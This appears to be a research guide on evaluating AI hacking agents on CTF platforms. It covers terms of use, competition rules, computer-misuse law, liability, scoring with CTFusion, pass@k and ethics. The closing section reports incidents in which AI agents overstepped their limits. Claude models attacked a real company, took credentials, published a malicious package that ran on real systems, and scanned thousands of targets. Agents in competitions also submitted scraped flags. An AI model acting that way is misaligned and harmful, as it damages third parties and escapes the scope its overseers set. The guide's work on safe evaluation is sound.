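Hack The Box does give such permission, and its AI Range service exists for this purpose. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 competition in which the company pitted eight teams of AI agents against human teams. A university can also sign an enterprise agreement, which overrides the standard User Agreement where the two conflict. But a subscription bought for teaching isn't enough by itself, because authorisation for AI use must be express.

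PentesterLab's *Terms and Conditions* (2026), last updated in June, prohibit using the Australian training site's exercises to train or benchmark AI systems. The same ban applies to ordinary vulnerability scanners and other security tools, even when a person operates them. Users may not put the exercises into a dataset, leaderboard or evaluation suite. The ban covers non-commercial work and any automated agent acting under the user's account. Unlike Hack The Box's clause, PentesterLab's AI clause has no exception for users with a suitable agreement. The company could still sign a separate contract that allows a test, but an evaluator should assume that testing is prohibited until it does.

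PentesterLab says the restriction protects the value of its content and its intended educational use. This concern is reasonable, because a published benchmark can spread a paid exercise and its solution well beyond the platform's subscribers. But the ban also prevents independent researchers from checking claims about AI hacking on these exercises, while a company with a private agreement could still check them. The platforms own the material and can make that choice, though it affects which results the public sees.

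### Platforms whose rules leave room for doubt

picoCTF is becoming CyLab Security Academy, which Carnegie Mellon University still runs. CyLab Security Academy's *Terms of Service* treat attacks on the scoring server, on other users or on any machine not explicitly designated as a target as cheating. Users may use tools from the internet but may not ask people there for help, and they must solve the problems themselves.

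The rules on prohibited uses don't mention AI agents. An evaluator could argue that an agent is a tool from the internet, but the university could reply that a user who starts an agent and waits for the flag hasn't solved anything. picoCTF's *Competition Rules* (2020) had the same ambiguity, since they set no limits on tools but allowed only eligible participants to solve challenges. The current terms also limit the content to personal, non-commercial use and prohibit copying it for other purposes. A team that wanted to save challenges on its own machines, as InterCode did, would have to ask about copying as well as about the agent.

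Other operators refer to automation in general terms. OCRI, which runs an educational CTF site, permits automated tools unless a challenge's rules restrict them. An agent probably counts as an automated tool, so this comes close to permission, though OCRI also limits each person to one account unless the organisers approve more. CTF7's *Terms of Service* ban automated tools, scripts and bots used "to gain an unfair advantage". An agent that stays off the scoreboard may not give anyone an advantage, but CTF7 could interpret the rule differently. It is better to email the operator and ask before running a test.

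iChunqiu is harder to assess. Ordinary web searches don't turn up a user agreement for the company or for Chunqiu Yunjing, although users may see one when they register. The many write-ups online show that people openly discuss the targets, but other users can't give permission on the company's behalf. Until an evaluator has the agreement that applies to their account, the cautious assumption is that they may practise on the targets themselves and need permission for anything else.

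Evaluators should also keep a dated copy of the terms they rely on, because terms change and a project that complied at the start may later breach them. Hack The Box and PentesterLab normally give 30 days' notice of important changes, but Carnegie Mellon's changes take effect as soon as the university posts them.

### Competitions that admit agents and competitions that ban them

Competition rules on AI now differ widely. UMassCTF's *"Old Fashioned" Division* (2026) describes a competition with two divisions that share the same challenges and servers. The Regular division, the only one with prizes, fully allows agents. In the Old Fashioned division, players may ask a chatbot to explain an idea or help write a script, but they may not hand a challenge to an agent and wait for the flag. An evaluator can therefore enter an agent openly in the Regular division without asking for an exception.

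LakeCTF, based at the Swiss university EPFL, bans the use of LLMs. *The no-LLM policy* rules out agents, chatbots and even code autocompletion, with an exception for machine translation. The organisers argue that competing now depends more on tuning an agent than on learning a skill, and they believe this discourages beginners and challenge writers. They considered allowing only free models, or AI without agents, but preferred a rule that everyone understands. They also weren't sure such limits would keep working, because free models might improve.

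The organisers say that they won't enforce the ban. Players use their own computers and could run a model there without anyone noticing. LakeCTF relies on trust, as it does for its rules against sharing flags or getting outside help. UMassCTF also relies on an honour system in its Old Fashioned division, having rejected monitoring software as too invasive.

Even if the organisers don't enforce their ban on language models, an evaluator who uses one does so without their consent. Secretly entering an agent would also take advantage of people who had agreed to compete without AI. It would be hard to defend to a research ethics committee, even if a court found it lawful.

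An evaluator sometimes needs permission from both the event organiser and the platform. Outside organisations can run events on Hack The Box and set their own rules. An event's integrity rules override the company's general rules on cheating, so an organiser can decide that using AI isn't cheating. But Hack The Box separately bans agents from accessing its platform without an agreement with the company, and the override doesn't clearly remove that requirement. The evaluator should ask the organiser to confirm that Hack The Box has agreed to the use of agents. According to Kearns and colleagues, platform operators have begun to let organisers switch AI use on or off for an event, which may make this easier to settle.

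### Breach of contract and unauthorised access in US law

If an evaluator breaks a platform's terms, the operator can close the account and may be able to sue. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in most countries, and it often breaches the platform's terms as well. However, sharing a password with a colleague may breach a contract without amounting to hacking, and breaking into the scoring server may be a crime even if the person never accepted any terms.

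The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access. Other provisions cover damaging a computer, for example by deliberately sending commands that disable a server. The Act applies to practically any computer connected to the internet, including many outside the United States, and allows some victims to sue.

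In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of exceeding authorised access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database he was allowed to use for work. The Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not violated the Act, because it covers people who enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not those who misuse information they are allowed to access. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open in a footnote whether only technical barriers can close it or whether contracts and policies can too.

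That footnote matters for AI tests. Suppose a researcher with a valid Hack The Box account connects an agent to a machine the company has assigned to them. This breaks the contract's ban on agents, but the researcher's account gives them access to that machine. If only technical barriers count, this is unlikely to be unauthorised access. If contracts count as well, a prosecutor could argue that the ban made the access unauthorised. The researcher would have a much weaker case if the agent broke into the company's payment system, which is off limits to users on either reading.

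An earlier decision is closer to the case of an agent acting for a user. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court considered software that entered Facebook accounts with the account holders' consent. The court held that breaking the website's terms of use did not by itself violate the Act, but that Power Ventures violated it by continuing after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The decision binds only courts in the western states and predates *Van Buren*, but it suggests that an evaluator's legal position gets much worse once an operator has told them to stop, and that a user's consent can't replace the operator's.

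In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The department defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to make that type of system, or its users, safer. The department also said that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself justify federal charges.

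An AI test on a CTF platform fits this definition poorly. The operator put the flaw there deliberately, and the evaluator wants to learn about the agent. The definition concerns the type of system that the researcher accessed, so the argument that better knowledge of AI hacking makes everyone safer may not satisfy it. The policy also does not protect against state prosecution or private lawsuits. It offers some reassurance to a team that makes an honest mistake, but it is a poor basis for planning a test without consent.

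### British, European and Chinese law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter in some ways. A person commits the basic offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised, even if the attempt fails. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control that kind of access and no consent from someone who does. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, whether the person intends the harm or is reckless about it. The Act also applies to people in the UK who attack computers abroad.

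The reference to a "kind" of access makes the operator's conditions important. In *Allison* (1999), an American Express employee was allowed to view the customer accounts assigned to her but had opened others. The House of Lords held that authority to view some data did not extend to other data of the same sort. A court might apply similar reasoning to a user who is allowed to attack one practice machine and moves on to another user's machine. It is less clear whether access by an agent is a different kind of access from the same user typing the commands. This uncertainty affects one of the platforms that AI researchers use most, Hack The Box, because it is an English company and English law governs its User Agreement. A researcher who has read the ban on agents would find it harder to claim that they didn't know about it.

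The 1990 Act contains no specific defence for good-faith security research. The government began reviewing the Act in 2021, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said it was working on a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities and observe certain safeguards. Until such a defence is in force, researchers depend on consent and on prosecutors' discretion. A defence designed for people who report unknown flaws might not cover someone who is testing an AI model on a known one.

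The EU's Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems draws the clearest line between breach of contract and crime. It requires member states to punish intentional access "without right", at least where the person gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Access is without right if neither the owner nor national law permits it. But the directive's introductory recitals state that breaching a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if the breach is the only basis for prosecution. They also exclude from criminal liability authorised security testing and people who didn't know their access was unauthorised.

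An evaluator in the EU still has to check national law, because the directive sets minimum rules and each country applies them through its own criminal code. Protection for researchers also varies by country. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without malicious intent, if they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority. Like the US policy, the Belgian protection was written for people who discover flaws and doesn't obviously cover a benchmark.

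China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, prohibits illegally intruding into other people's networks, disrupting them or stealing their data. Serious cases can also fall under the criminal code. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI, which supports research and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring. The article doesn't settle who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a system.

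Another amendment matters more to foreign teams. The original law allowed action against people abroad who attacked China's critical infrastructure and caused serious consequences. The amended version covers any activity from abroad that endangers the country's network security. Attacking a practice target with iChunqiu's consent should not be covered. An agent that leaves the target and enters the company's other systems might be, even if both the evaluator and the agent are in Europe.

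### Who answers for an agent's actions

Under a platform's terms, the account holder is usually responsible for what an agent does. Carnegie Mellon makes users responsible for everything that happens under their username. Hack The Box holds them responsible for all access that originates from their credentials, even when one program has delegated its access to another. Both rules apply regardless of what the user intended.

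Kearns and colleagues report that some participants' agents in the 2026 picoCTF competition scanned ports and submitted large numbers of wrong flags faster than a person could. Some of these actions led to disqualification, which could only apply to the person who had entered the agent. Several participants protested that they had not meant to cheat. Their agents had found websites that claimed to publish the flags, copied false ones and submitted them without checking. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary and largely qualitative, since it combines some participants' submission logs with participants' own accounts. Still, it is plausible that the agents broke the rules without being told to.

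Criminal law is harder to apply because the offences depend on what a person did and what they intended or knew. An agent is not a legal person and can't be a defendant. If an evaluator tells it to attack a system outside the scope, the evaluator has used software to commit the act. The case is more difficult if the agent goes outside the scope by itself while the evaluator believes it is still attacking the permitted target. The evaluator caused the access in one sense, but may not have intended it or known that it was unauthorised.

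Courts have yet to give clear guidance on that situation. The evaluator's knowledge would probably matter a lot. An evaluator who stops the agent the first time it leaves the target has a better argument than one who has seen this happen in three earlier runs and starts a fourth. In British law, the offence of impairing a computer covers recklessness, so ignoring a known risk could be enough for liability if the agent damages a service. In a civil case, the owner might argue that the evaluator was negligent, which requires no intent to break in.

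Responsibility can extend beyond the person running the test. A university may have to answer for staff who were doing their jobs. Under the EU directive, member states must be able to hold an organisation liable if poor supervision allowed someone under its authority to commit an offence for its benefit. That rule still assumes a human offender, so it doesn't resolve cases where an agent acts without one. The agent's developer might also share the blame if a defect caused the intrusion, although the evaluator would have to prove this. A written agreement can settle in advance who pays for damage and who has to stop the test, but it can't decide criminal liability.

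### The model provider must also allow the test

A language model's provider can prohibit hacking that the platform operator allows. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, prohibits using its models to compromise computers or networks, but the company supports work such as finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, under which it verifies the identity of users who want fewer restrictions on security work. Evaluators should check the rules for the model and account they plan to use, because providers revise them often and may apply stricter limits to their most capable models.

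Asking first is also practical because a test on a CTF platform can look much like a real attack to the model provider's monitoring system, since the commands are the same. The provider might block some requests or suspend the account halfway through, and the agent's low score would then partly reflect the provider's safeguards. If the model refuses, the evaluator should report the refusal or apply for suitable access. Disguising the task to get around a safeguard may breach the provider's terms, and the platform operator cannot authorize it.

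A team that runs an openly available model on its own hardware has no provider watching its requests. It still has to follow the model's licence and get permission from the target's operator.

### An example: 20 CVE targets

Suppose a team at an English university wants to run an agent five times on each of 20 CVE targets on Chunqiu Yunjing, 100 runs in total. It also wants to publish the results alongside the platform's user pass rates.

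The team first asks iChunqiu for permission. The request should reach someone who can make commitments for the company, such as its legal or business department. Approval from a forum moderator or customer support isn't enough. The team should send the request in both Chinese and English, and attach the proposed list of targets so that the company knows what it is agreeing to. It should also ask iChunqiu to confirm that its hosting provider allows the test, since the team has no contract with that provider.

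Next, the team obtains the model provider's permission and checks that whoever hosts the agent allows outgoing attack traffic. It also needs approval within the university, where the legal office can review the agreement and the ethics committee can consider the effect on other users. The IT security staff need to know when the test will run, or they may mistake the agent for malware on a university computer.

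The written permission should cover at least the following points:

| Point | What the team and iChunqiu might agree |
|---|---|
| Parties | The university and iChunqiu, with the name and position of the person who signs for each |
| Users and software | The named researchers, their accounts, the agent and the model version |
| Targets | The 20 CVE numbers, and only the host and port that the platform issues for each run |
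| Permitted actions | Exploiting the flaw, running commands on the target and reading the flag |
| Prohibited actions | Attacking the website, the scoring system, other users' targets or neighbouring machines |
| Volume | 100 runs between fixed dates, with a maximum request rate and number of targets running at once |
| Identification | A fixed internet address from which all the agent's traffic will come |
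| Terms set aside | Any clauses on automation, AI benchmarking, copying or shared accounts that would otherwise forbid the test |
| Data | What the team may store and publish, including logs, flags and user pass rates |
| Problems | Contacts on both sides, an immediate stop on request, and a duty to report any access outside the scope |

The clause waiving platform terms is easy to forget. If iChunqiu writes only that the team is welcome to use the platform, it may have given the team no more permission than any registered user already has. The permission should explicitly mention an autonomous AI agent and state that the purpose is evaluation. It should also cover publication in a separate sentence, because permission to attack a target doesn't automatically include permission to copy it into a public benchmark.

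The team should decide in advance what to do if the agent finds a new flaw in the platform itself. The obvious first step is to report it privately to iChunqiu. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid passing details of an undisclosed vulnerability in a network product to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. A British team with Chinese partners should therefore get legal advice before it discusses such a flaw within the group.

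If iChunqiu doesn't answer, the team still has only the permission its existing accounts give it. It can't treat silence as agreement to something the company hasn't considered. The team can send a reminder through another channel and set a date after which it will change its plans. If it obtains the user agreement in the meantime and the agreement clearly allows automated tools, as OCRI does, the team could run the agent within those terms. If the agreement bans AI benchmarking or is unclear about it, the team should not run the agent on the platform. A refusal would leave the team in a worse position than silence, because the researchers could no longer claim to have misunderstood.

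The team can still run the test on its own isolated machines. It can look for the same 20 CVEs in VulHub, the collection that PentestAgent used, and build any that are missing. It then doesn't need iChunqiu's consent, provided that it doesn't copy the company's files, but it still needs the model provider's permission and the university's approval. The main drawback is that the team can't compare its results directly with Chunqiu Yunjing's pass rates, because the local versions may differ in difficulty.

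## Running and scoring the agent without disturbing other users

Even with the operator's approval, a test can spoil other people's practice or competition. An agent takes a place on the scoreboard, uses servers that other players need, and may break a machine they are still working on. The evaluator's setup largely determines how much of this happens, and it also affects what the score means.

Lee and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, built CTFusion, which shows how to run several agents in one competition. It connects them to CTFd, an open-source program that organisers use to publish challenges, check flags and keep score. At least 45 of the 192 online competitions that CTFtime recorded between January and August 2025 used CTFd. Lee and colleagues couldn't determine the software for another 73.

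### Accounts and connection

Lee and colleagues wanted to compare six agents, made by combining three language models with two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Giving each agent its own account would have added six teams to the scoreboard, and a challenge that all six solved would have counted as six solves. Competition rules also often forbid multiple accounts, as US Cyber Games' *Season VI, US Cyber Open CTFs* does.

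If the agents share one account, their results get mixed up. CTFd marks a challenge as solved for the whole team as soon as one agent submits the flag, so the other five would see that it was solved and could no longer earn credit for it. Some competitions also forbid people from sharing an account. picoCTF (2025) required each participant to have their own, even within a team. A researcher working alone could probably run all the agents under one account without breaking this rule, but several researchers could not share that account.

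Each agent needs its own container with the same processor and memory limits, so that one can't read another's files or slow it down. All their traffic should come from one known IP address, which lets the organisers recognise it and contact the evaluator if something goes wrong.

Testing the whole connection on a practice challenge before the event is worthwhile. Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven competitions during 2025, and set-up problems affected some of the results. In one, the researchers gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. In another, ranked partly on speed, a researcher started Claude 32 minutes late. Claude finished 30th of 161 teams, and Anthropic calculated that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time.

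### How CTFusion keeps a separate record for each agent

CTFusion places two programs between the agents and CTFd. One is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. The other is a proxy, which receives every flag the agents submit. Suppose agents A and B attempt the same challenge:

1. Both agents request the challenge from the MCP server, which gives them the description and files. CTFusion downloads each file from CTFd only once.
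2. Each agent works in its own container and submits a possible flag to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks whether any agent has already solved the challenge. If A's flag is the first correct one, the proxy forwards it to CTFd under the shared account.
4. The proxy marks the challenge as solved in A's record and returns the result only to A. B's record still shows it as unsolved.
5. When B later submits a flag, the proxy checks it locally, without contacting CTFd, and updates B's record.

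The public scoreboard therefore shows one team with one solve, while the evaluator has a separate result for each agent.

Lee and colleagues don't discuss a problem with the third step. Before the first solve, the proxy has no correct flag to check guesses against, so it presumably has to send wrong ones to CTFd as well. Some competitions temporarily lock out teams that submit wrong flags; the *General Rules* of one small event mention this penalty. If A's wrong guesses triggered a lockout, B would have to wait too, even if it had the right flag. The proxy could reduce this risk by rejecting strings in the wrong format, blocking duplicate guesses and limiting how many guesses each agent can make.

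Checking flags locally also works only if everyone gets the same flag. If a challenge generates a new flag each time someone starts the target, a correct flag from one start won't match the flag from another, and the proxy could mark it wrong. An evaluator can handle such challenges by writing a solver script, as Muzsai and colleagues did for picoCTF, or by asking the organisers for another way to check answers.

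The agents may still affect each other through the target. If the organisers give each team one running copy, one agent could crash the service while another is attacking it, or leave behind a file that makes the other's work easier. Separate records in the proxy don't prevent this. The evaluator could run the agents on that challenge one at a time and restart the target between runs.

Teams that only want to win have no reason to keep their agents separate. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes the winners of the 2026 competition at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. They ran several models in parallel, and another model passed useful discoveries between them. Their result measures the whole group, so it doesn't show what any one model could have done alone.

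Rules on submission may also require changes to the proxy. US Cyber Games limits the submission rate and prohibits scripts that repeatedly submit flags, so an evaluator there would need an exception or a person to confirm each submission. Saving all the flags until the end isn't a safe alternative, because some events forbid hoarding. One is UIUCTF, which was among the five competitions in the CTFusion study. SIGPwny, the student club that runs it, lists the rule on its event page, *UIUCTF 2025* (2025).

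### Instructions, limits and human help

The agent needs at least the challenge description, the files, the target's address and the flag format. Anything else may make the task easier, so evaluators should publish the exact prompt. Lee and colleagues' prompt for a version of D-CIPHER with web search also listed two hacking programs installed in the container. It told the agent to give up if it thought it couldn't continue, which might end some attempts that would have succeeded with more time.

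At BSidesSF, the writer for Include Security gave Claude a one-line instruction for each challenge, then switched between windows and occasionally steered it in a better direction. That is a reasonable way to compete with an AI assistant, but an evaluator measuring an autonomous agent should either ban such interventions or record each one and report those attempts separately.

In CTFusion, an attempt ends when the agent submits a correct flag, has used about $3 of model access, or stops on its own. A cost limit is easy to budget for, but $3 buys much more text from a cheap model than from an expensive one, and prices change. Evaluators should also report the amount of text processed and the elapsed time.

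Lee and colleagues recorded how 3,024 attempts ended on local copies of older challenges:

| How the attempt ended | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 158 | 5% |
| Reached the cost limit | 1,296 | 43% |
| Stopped because a program hung | 870 | 29% |
| Agent gave up | 700 | 23% |

Programs hung, for example, when an agent opened an interactive text editor and couldn't exit it, or when it wrote a script that never finished. Hung programs accounted for 39% of D-CIPHER's failures but only 21% of EnIGMA's, so part of the difference between the two agents may come from how well they handle such programs. Evaluators should decide before the run which interruptions count as failures. It is fair to count a hang against an agent that opened the editor, but fairer to repeat the attempt if the evaluator's server lost its connection.

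### Repeated attempts and pass@k

A language model's output varies from run to run, so one attempt is weak evidence of what an agent can do. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it for one challenge, the evaluator runs n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the number of successes, c. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible group of k attempts, and the top counts the groups that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance of picking k failures, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeded.

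Suppose an agent succeeds once in five attempts. For k = 1, four of the five attempts are failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. For k = 3, four of the ten possible groups of attempts contain only failures, so pass@3 is 0.6. For k = 5, the only possible group includes the success, so pass@5 is 1. All three rates describe the same performance, so a success rate reported without k is ambiguous.

The formula with combinations gives an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one success in three tries. Calculating it directly from the 20% success rate, as 1 − 0.8³, gives 0.49. This simpler method gives answers that are too low on average because the 20% is itself only an estimate from five attempts.

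For a whole set of targets, evaluators average the estimates. For PentestGPT's results on the ten Hack The Box machines described earlier, the formula gives a pass@1 of 34%, a pass@3 of 49% and a pass@5 of 50%. The score rises sharply from one attempt to three but barely changes with two more, because PentestGPT failed every attempt on five of the machines.

The right k depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed may need only one success in ten attempts, so pass@10 could be informative. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders or break the service, pass@1 is more relevant. It is best to choose k before the test and publish n and c for each target, so that readers can calculate pass@k for other values of k.

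The formula works only if the evaluator completes all n attempts, even after a success. Lee and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if any of up to three attempts succeeded. Six agents making three attempts at each of the 180 local challenges would have made 3,240 attempts. The total in the table is smaller, which suggests that agents normally stopped once they had succeeded. The pass@3 figures are still valid, but an evaluator estimating pass@1 from such data could use only the first attempt at each challenge.

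Each attempt should also start from the same conditions, with an empty working folder, no memory of earlier attempts and a restored target. If the second attempt can use notes from the first, the two are closer to one long attempt. Evaluators can restart a private target freely, but restarting a shared machine can wipe out other users' progress. If the organisers don't provide private copies, the evaluator may have to settle for one attempt per agent, which gives a less precise result.

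### Why a timed event leaves wide error bars

The schedule of the CTFusion study shows why Lee and colleagues could not calculate reliable confidence intervals. UIUCTF had 31 challenges and ran for 48 hours from midnight on 26 July 2025. WWCTF, another of the five competitions, had 55 challenges and started 12 hours later. With six agents and three attempts at each challenge, the two events could require up to 1,548 attempts in 60 hours, or one every 2.3 minutes, on a single server with a six-core processor. At $3 per attempt, the maximum cost was about $4,600. Ten attempts per challenge would have raised the maximum to 5,160 attempts and about $15,500.

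Running an agent only a few times on a challenge leaves its success rate very uncertain. If it succeeds once in five independent attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on that challenge runs from about 1% to 72%. Testing on a small number of challenges also adds uncertainty. An agent that solves three of 31 has a success rate of 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 26% if the 31 are treated as a random sample of similar challenges.

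More attempts would narrow only the first kind of uncertainty. To learn how an agent would do on other challenges, an evaluator has to enter more competitions. The evaluator can continue after the deadline if the organisers leave the servers running, but players may have published solutions by then. Late attempts should therefore not be pooled with those made during the event.

### Points, ranks and prizes

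CTFusion reduces the effect on the scoreboard but doesn't remove it. The shared account still occupies a rank, which moves every team below it down one place. The account also combines the solves of all six agents, so it can rank higher than any of them would alone. In UIUCTF, the best individual agent scored high enough for 335th place among 985 teams. The shared account had that agent's solves plus any that only the others found.

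The team's solves can also change other teams' points. Many competitions use dynamic scoring, in which a challenge loses value as more teams solve it. According to Include Security, the hardest challenges can be worth up to ten times as much as the easiest.

Suppose team X has solved one challenge worth 500 points and team Y has solved others worth 490 in total. If the agent then solves X's challenge, the challenge's value drops to 480 for everyone who has solved it, which puts Y ahead of X even though neither team has solved anything new. Forwarding one solve instead of six makes such changes smaller and less likely, but a single solve can still change the ranking.

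Early solves can matter more as agents improve. At BSidesSF in 2026, 16 teams solved every challenge, and speed decided their ranking. The leading teams had software that checked for new challenges and submitted flags automatically. An evaluator who entered a similar agent could easily take the $1,500 first prize from a team competing for it.

Prizes often extend well down the ranking. UIUCTF paid $128 to each team from sixth to tenth place. CTFtime (2025) lists $4,000 in cash for SekaiCTF, another event in the CTFusion study, and SekaiCTF's top two teams also qualified for a final in China. The CTFusion agents finished far below the prize places. A stronger agent might reach one, and refusing the prize afterwards helps the next team only if the organisers correct the ranking. By then, a team may also have changed its strategy because it thought it could no longer win a prize.

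The best solution is an unranked account whose solves don't affect point values. The evaluator has to ask for both the unranked status and the fixed point values, since hiding a team from the scoreboard doesn't necessarily stop its solves from lowering a challenge's value. If the organisers can't offer this, they could agree to remove the team and recalculate everyone's points before announcing the results, which would at least protect the final ranking.

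### Shared machines and server load

An agent can ruin a shared machine for other people without leaving the permitted target. Once it has administrator rights, it might change a password, delete the flag, fill the disk or kill the vulnerable service. It might also leave its attack script in a public folder, where the next user could find the solution. US Cyber Games forbids players from locking shared files, changing their permissions or uploading programs that sabotage others. Hack The Box also bans interfering with other users' access and progress.

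Private copies of the target avoid most of these problems. If only a shared machine is available, the evaluator should instruct the agent to read the flag, leave existing files and accounts alone, and remove anything it created. The evaluator also needs to watch the session, because the agent may not comply. After each attempt, someone should check that the service still works and promptly report any damage. The agent shouldn't try to repair the machine, because it could fix the flaw that other users are trying to exploit.

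Server load is harder to notice from the agent's side. Lee and colleagues write that CTFusion makes fewer requests than typical human participants do, but they don't publish request counts. Downloading files once and checking later flags locally reduces the load on CTFd, but the agents still have to send their attacks to the vulnerable services. Six agents with three attempts each could send 18 series of attacks, where a human team might send one or two.

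US Cyber Games asks players to work offline as much as possible. When a web challenge comes with source code, they should test their attack on their own computer before starting the official target, which is available only for a limited time. An evaluator can likewise give each agent a local copy to experiment on, limit its requests to the official server and start the agents at different times. These limits may slow the agent down, so the evaluator should report them with the results.

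### Telling organisers and players about the agent

Lee and colleagues chose competitions that used CTFd, covered varied types of challenge and allowed programs to connect. They don't report asking any organisers for permission to enter AI agents. In their ethics statement, they describe the competitions as authorised and participation as consensual. But people who enter a hacking competition agree to compete with other teams under its rules, not to take part in a test of AI agents. SIGPwny published an email address on the event page, so asking would have been easy.

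Anthropic's 2025 entries show how informal such tests can be. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Keane Lucas first entered Claude in picoCTF on a whim, from a hotel, after realising that the competition had begun. Anthropic writes that it entered the competitions "quietly" and doesn't say which organisers knew. The Hack The Box competition was designed to compare AI agents with people, so everyone there could expect AI opponents, but picoCTF is aimed mainly at high-school students, who had less reason to expect them.

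*When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (2026), a participant's account, describes a later, more open test at the regional final of a US college network-defense competition in March 2026. Two Anthropic research fellows fielded a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents, which defended the same systems as the student teams and received an official score and rank.

Disclosure might change the result in a contest like this, because human attackers can treat the AI team differently. In an earlier qualifying round, they attacked Claude less aggressively than they attacked the student teams, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. In an ordinary CTF, the challenges are the same for everyone, so disclosing the agent has little downside for the evaluator. The account name can show that it's an AI, and the profile can name the institution and give a contact address.

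*Chain of Thought F***s everybody* (Apvrille and Cauquil, 2026) reports that NorthSec asked players in May 2026 to declare any flag they had found with AI or submit it through a dedicated MCP server. UMassCTF ran a separate copy of CTFd for each of its two divisions, so agents could not affect the ranking of teams competing without them. Both divisions used the same challenge servers, so the separation did not reduce the load on them.

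### Keeping and publishing transcripts

A full transcript lets the evaluator check how the agent got the flag and lets the organisers investigate a complaint. It should contain every command with its output and timestamp, each submitted flag, the model version and settings, the cost, any human intervention and every reset of the target. Organisers may need some of this to confirm the results. US Cyber Games, for example, can ask for an explanation of any solved challenge at any time and requires one from top performers before it awards prizes.

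Publishing the transcript too early gives other people the solution. US Cyber Games lets players share solutions only after the competition ends. Hack The Box makes players wait until the target retires, and material reserved for business customers must stay within the customer's organisation even then. Its ban on AI evaluation still covers retired targets, so an evaluator should get explicit permission to release transcripts.

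Even with the flag removed, the commands in a transcript show how to find it again. Until the platform retires the target, the evaluator can publish overall results and give the full transcripts only to the organisers and to reviewers who agree to keep them private. The evaluator can also immediately publish a cryptographic hash of each transcript, a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later receives the transcript can recalculate the hash to check that nobody has altered the file.

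Even after the platform retires a target, transcripts need editing before publication because they may contain access keys, VPN details or messages from other users on a shared machine. Publishing a transcript also makes the solution available for training future models, so evaluators who want to reuse a target have good reason to keep its transcript private for longer.

### When users become research subjects

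Lee and colleagues' ethics board approved the CTFusion study with an exemption. The researchers say they observed competitions anonymously and collected no information that identified individuals. An exemption generally means a study falls into a low-risk category that doesn't need full review. It doesn't replace permission from the organisers, who decide who may enter and what happens on their servers.

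Whether competitors are research subjects depends partly on what data the researchers use. Under the US rules for federally funded research, a person can be a subject if researchers obtain information about them by interacting with them or changing their environment, or if researchers use their identifiable private information. A study that uses only a platform's published pass rate probably doesn't meet this definition. It is less clear whether a study does if it records when each named player solved each challenge. Usernames are often pseudonyms, but many people reuse them across sites, and a small team may be easy to identify.

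Entering an agent can also change the competitors' environment. If researchers only measure the agent, an ethics board may decide that the competitors are not subjects. But they are clearly part of the experiment if researchers study whether teams work faster or give up sooner when an AI is ahead of them. Not disclosing the agent would then raise the question of whether researchers may deceive people who never agreed to take part. Events for school students need particular care, because children usually can't give consent on their own.

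Evaluators should therefore consult the ethics board before the event and describe both what the agent will do and what data they will collect. For most comparisons, they can save the number of solves for each challenge and the distribution of scores, without names. If they need individual records, they also need the platform's agreement. Hack The Box, for instance, forbids collecting its users' personal data without authorisation, even data that any account holder can see.

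## Keeping the agent inside the permitted target

An evaluator with a local copy of the target can block every other network connection. On a live platform, the agent needs a route to someone else's servers, and that route usually leads to other systems too. Hack The Box's VPN also reaches other users' machines. Chunqiu Yunjing's targets are on the public internet, so an agent that can reach them can also reach iChunqiu's website and everything else online unless something blocks it.

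If the agent takes over the target and uses it to connect to neighbouring systems, those connections start on the platform's server and don't pass through the evaluator's firewall, so the evaluator depends on the platform to block them.

In the summer of 2026, several organisations reported that AI agents had attacked real systems during security tests. AI companies, a contractor and a government institute ran these tests in private environments rather than on public CTF platforms, though most of the tasks were CTF challenges.

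### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs and found six in which this happened, all involving CTF challenges in an environment run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

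In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real organisation. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real web domain. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

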